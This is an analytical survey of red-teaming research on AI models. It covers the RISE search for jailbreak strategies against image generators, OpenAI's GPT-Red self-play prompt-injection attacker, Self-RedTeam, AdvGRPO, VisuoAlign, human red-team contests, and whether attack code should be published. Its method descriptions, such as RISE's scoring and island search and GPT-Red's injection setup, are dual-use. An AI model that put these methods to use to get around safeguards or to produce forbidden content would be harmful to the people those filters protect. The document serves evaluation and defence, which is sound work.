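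Researchers have also attacked a consumer product directly. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) describes how the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, to produce violent and sexualised images by slightly changing a widely known prompt. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers say they then found other ways around these. The case shows that the product as a whole failed, but it doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

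### Image tests in the companies' own reports

OpenAI tests its models on forbidden requests that combine text and an image. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the model's August versions, gives the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Answers within the rules (%) | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 99.2 | 98.2 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
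| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 98.6 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 98.4 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 99.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor in all four categories, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The four categories leave out weapons, hacking and most other crime, which are common goals in research on image attacks. OpenAI ran the test at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use those settings. The system card describes a test made up of forbidden requests and does not mention an attacker that revises them after a refusal.

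OpenAI repeated the image test on GPT-6 Astra and reports a general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a statistically insignificant drop on hate. The card's jailbreak section covers written prompts and multi-turn conversations but doesn't mention images. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the test also measures resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The model passes the multi-turn test only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

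OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The same search would take about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The company planned to continue searching after release and to retest each reported jailbreak after fixing it.

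Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives safety scores only as changes from an earlier model, so readers can tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Google's test but not how often it fails. According to the card, these scores come from automated evaluations, not red teaming.

Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Claude Fable 5's filters are and are not meant to block, and a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It designed the safeguards of the later Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for some searches for software flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

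Outside researchers have tested some predecessors of these models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluates seven models with benchmarks and established jailbreaks, and its tests include image input and image generation. The published tests of IDEATOR, JPRO, TreeTeaming, HACA, MM-Plan and MAMJ don't include GPT-6, the Claude Fable 5 series or Gemini 4.

### RISE against commercial image generators

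Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at the company White Circle attacked image generators, which take text and return a picture, through the providers' APIs with the filters in place. Their program, RISE, searches for strategies, which are sets of written instructions for producing prompts. It starts from one short generic strategy and a few one-sentence scenarios.

RISE runs 16 separate searches, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over. On each island, it picks a strategy to revise, with a probability proportional to

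$$w = \frac{\sigma\big(10\,(F - F_{\text{median}})\big)}{1+n}$$

*F* is the strategy's score, *n* is the number of times RISE has picked it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the median score is 0.30. A strategy that scores 0.50 and has been picked three times gets a weight of 0.88/4 = 0.22. One that scores 0.35 and has never been picked gets 0.62, so RISE is almost three times as likely to pick it, despite its lower score.

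A language model without refusal training reads the chosen strategy's recent results and writes a new version. RISE tries this version on one prompt per scenario, then drops it if it scores clearly worse than the original or tests it more fully if it doesn't. The final score is the average of the three best prompts, because most prompts fail and averaging all of them would mainly reward strategies that avoid being blocked. In a small local test, scoring by the five best prompts gave a 2.9% success rate, compared with 0.9% when scoring by the average of all prompts.

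Every ten steps, each island sends one strategy to another. Without these moves, the success rate in the local test fell to 0.6%. After 2,500 calls to the target, RISE stops revising strategies and uses another 1,500 calls on the five best, giving more calls to those that keep succeeding.

The main test was for nudity. Each prompt produced three images and counted as a success if at least one was explicit. The table covers the final 1,500 calls.

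| Successful prompts (%) | According to the judge model | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI, 2023) | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google, 2026) | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI, 2026) | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Reviewers from the research team confirmed only 55% to 65% of the successes that the judge had counted, even though the team had written the judge's criteria carefully and checked them against human labels. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately.

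The oldest of the three models had the highest confirmed rate of forbidden nude images, although a Swiss news report, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026), repeats a claim that newer models are even more vulnerable. On self-injury, however, the estimated rate was 47% for Nano Banana 2 and 11% for GPT-Image-2, compared with 0.9% for DALL·E 3. RISE had used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts on that topic, which may explain part of the gap.

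Kharlapenko and colleagues also reran earlier attacks and found that most of their reported success disappeared. RPG-RT, for example, had a reported success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3. In the rerun, a widely used nudity detector counted successes on 17 of 33 prompts (52%), while the better judge counted 3 successful images in 990 calls (0.3%). Comparing these percentages exaggerates the drop, because the first is a share of prompts and the second a share of calls. If the 3 images came from different prompts, the judge's rate would be 9% of prompts. Three other methods had no confirmed successes. The researchers call their reruns best-effort because they didn't have all the original data.

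Another of their experiments shows how much filters matter. They trained two earlier kinds of attacker against a local image generator with a lenient filter, and 8% of the images from one kind and 13% from the other counted as successes. Both rates fell to zero when they used a stricter filter with the same generator.

### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, the attacker it trained through self-play, to test and harden its models. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker and several defenders together, using about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model.

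Each training round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The program chooses one place in the defender's input that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender through a tool. It can revise the attack many times before submitting a final version. The program checks that this version follows the rules, inserts it in the chosen place and lets the defender continue.

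GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to do the task. Training then updates both models. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against a varied group of defenders made GPT-Red search for each one's weaknesses.

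GPT-Red often has access to the defender's probability for each token, which outside attackers usually lack. It also did well with less information in a test on a vending machine business run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real system, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

OpenAI reported in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that the model succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Training explains only part of that lead, because GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test drafts on the defender.

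OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also kept entire datasets and one type of task out of training to use as tests. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests, though *GPT-Red* notes that labelling errors keep some scores below 100%. OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra and reports that the model's resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

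All these gains are for prompt injection. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks of refusal training and on attacks it had to deliver as images, such as an altered receipt or a banner on a web page, but OpenAI has not published comparable gains for either. GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker like MAMJ. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't make GPT-5.6 refuse legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures.

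### A safety guarantee with conditions

The 2025 paper *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* had already used self-play for text jailbreaks, on a much smaller scale. In its system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both the attacker, which rewrites requests to get past the defender, and the defender, which answers them. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, such a defender would answer every prompt safely.

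The proof treats training as a game in which a reward model gives each exchange a score from −1 to 1. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0, and any score of 0 or more counts as safe. The proof assumes that the game has reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt still drew an answer that scored below 0, the attacker could improve its own result by sending that prompt every time, which would push the defender's average below 0. The attacker can't improve its result at an equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

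The argument is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. Nobody can confirm that training has reached an equilibrium without knowing the best possible attack, which is what red teaming is meant to find. "Safe" means only that the reward model scored the answer as safe, so the guarantee is subject to all of that model's mistakes. The researchers also changed the rewards for actual training, so the training game differs from the one in the proof. In training, the defender gains points for refusing a harmful request and loses points for refusing a harmless one.

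The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is. The paper reports that its defender's robustness on one set of adversarial prompts was 65.5% higher than that of a defender trained against a fixed attacker.

### Training attacker and defender in turns

Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses GRPO, the method behind MM-Plan and MAMJ, to train two separate text models, an attacker and a defender. An earlier project had tried GRPO for this and found it unstable. Microsoft's version, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone so that the defender doesn't overpower it at the start. It then alternates between the two, updating one for a fixed number of steps while the other stays unchanged.

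The attacker earns one reward for how harmful the defender's answer is and another for how well its own prompt follows the assigned strategy. AdvGRPO standardises each reward separately before combining them. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0, 1 and 1 for harm, and 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the prompt. If AdvGRPO added the rewards first, the prompt score would hardly matter because it varies so little. With separate standardisation and equal weights, the combined scores are −2, 0, 0 and 2, so both rewards count equally. The drawback is that the second attempt, which failed to produce a harmful answer, now scores the same as the third, which succeeded but followed its strategy slightly less well.

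Unlike MM-Plan, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message and earns a reward for every turn. It became effective against models it hadn't trained on, but GRPO reduced the variety of its attacks, and two published remedies didn't help. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to harden models, because a defender that trains against a narrow set of attacks may have little protection against the rest.

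### VisuoAlign's tree search

*VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search for defence, finding lines of reasoning that lead to safe answers and training the target model on them. LLaVAShield's search, by contrast, looks for harmful conversations. Each step in VisuoAlign's tree changes the prompt, for example by adding a safety check, and the reward combines the safety of the result with how well it still does the task. The search produced 10,000 training examples from harmful questions paired with images.

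The trained model also checks its own reasoning while it answers. At each step, it estimates the risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and refuses if the estimate is above 0.5.

On one benchmark, VisuoAlign cut the jailbreak success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 78% to 33%. When random sampling replaced its tree search, the rate was 55%. VisuoAlign also reduced the success rates of three types of image attack from around 80% to between 18% and 25%. The paper doesn't describe any of these attacks as adapting to the defence, so this was a fixed test, which is easier to pass than an adaptive one.

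Some of the results are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report a "safety rate" of 92% on the same benchmark where 33% of jailbreaks succeeded. These add up to more than 100%, so the safety rate can't be the share of jailbreaks that failed in the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Making the model refuse at a lower risk level should also have reduced the jailbreak rate, but raised it from 33% to 39%.

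VisuoAlign raised the average response time from 0.31 to 1.52 seconds. The paper doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. This is a major omission for a defence that works by refusing, because a model that refused everything would have a jailbreak rate of zero.

The two joint training projects address this problem directly. AdvGRPO mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards helpful answers to them. Self-RedTeam has the attacker write harmless requests that look suspicious and penalises the defender for refusing them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports that letting the attacker and defender reason privately led to a 95.3% improvement on such requests.

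### What people add

Companies still pay people to attack their models. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The contest covers indirect prompt injection, and the organisers planned to add new scenarios each week until early November. The public contest uses models with guardrails, while vetted participants in private contests sometimes attack models without them.

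Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, was about jailbreaks. Participants jailbroke some open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled people usually jailbroke them within about a day. The most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn reports that fewer people have both the skill and the willingness to take part as models have improved and contests have moved on to agents.

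Companies may still need these people despite GPT-Red's 84% against 13%, because GPT-Red worked on scenarios that people had designed, with goals that people had set. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT-Red* paper that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

### Publishing attack code

Researchers disagree about how much of an automated attacker to publish. Open code lets others check results and lets developers without a red team test their own models. The RISE researchers had to rebuild one competing method because its code was not available, so nobody can tell whether its poor results came from the method or from their version of it. The code for Self-RedTeam, by contrast, is public.

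The argument against publication is that criminals can run the same program. RISE's strategies are especially sensitive because they often worked on new scenarios and could speed up a search for jailbreaks in another model, whereas a company can block a single leaked prompt fairly easily.

Most of the teams behind recent attackers have released only part of their work. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal but has published examples of its attacks that worked on older models. The MM-Plan researchers released their benchmark but withheld the attacker's weights. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release their program and some of the judge's criteria, but not the strategies, the final prompts or the unsafe images. They say they coordinate with the affected companies before publishing.

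Withholding the strategies probably delays misuse more than it prevents it, because the paper explains the search in detail, the search uses a public language model, and a full run takes only about 4,000 calls to the target. Withholding them also keeps outside researchers from checking how many different weaknesses RISE found. Sharing the strategies privately with the affected companies would let them fix the weaknesses, but it wouldn't help smaller developers whose models may have the same ones.
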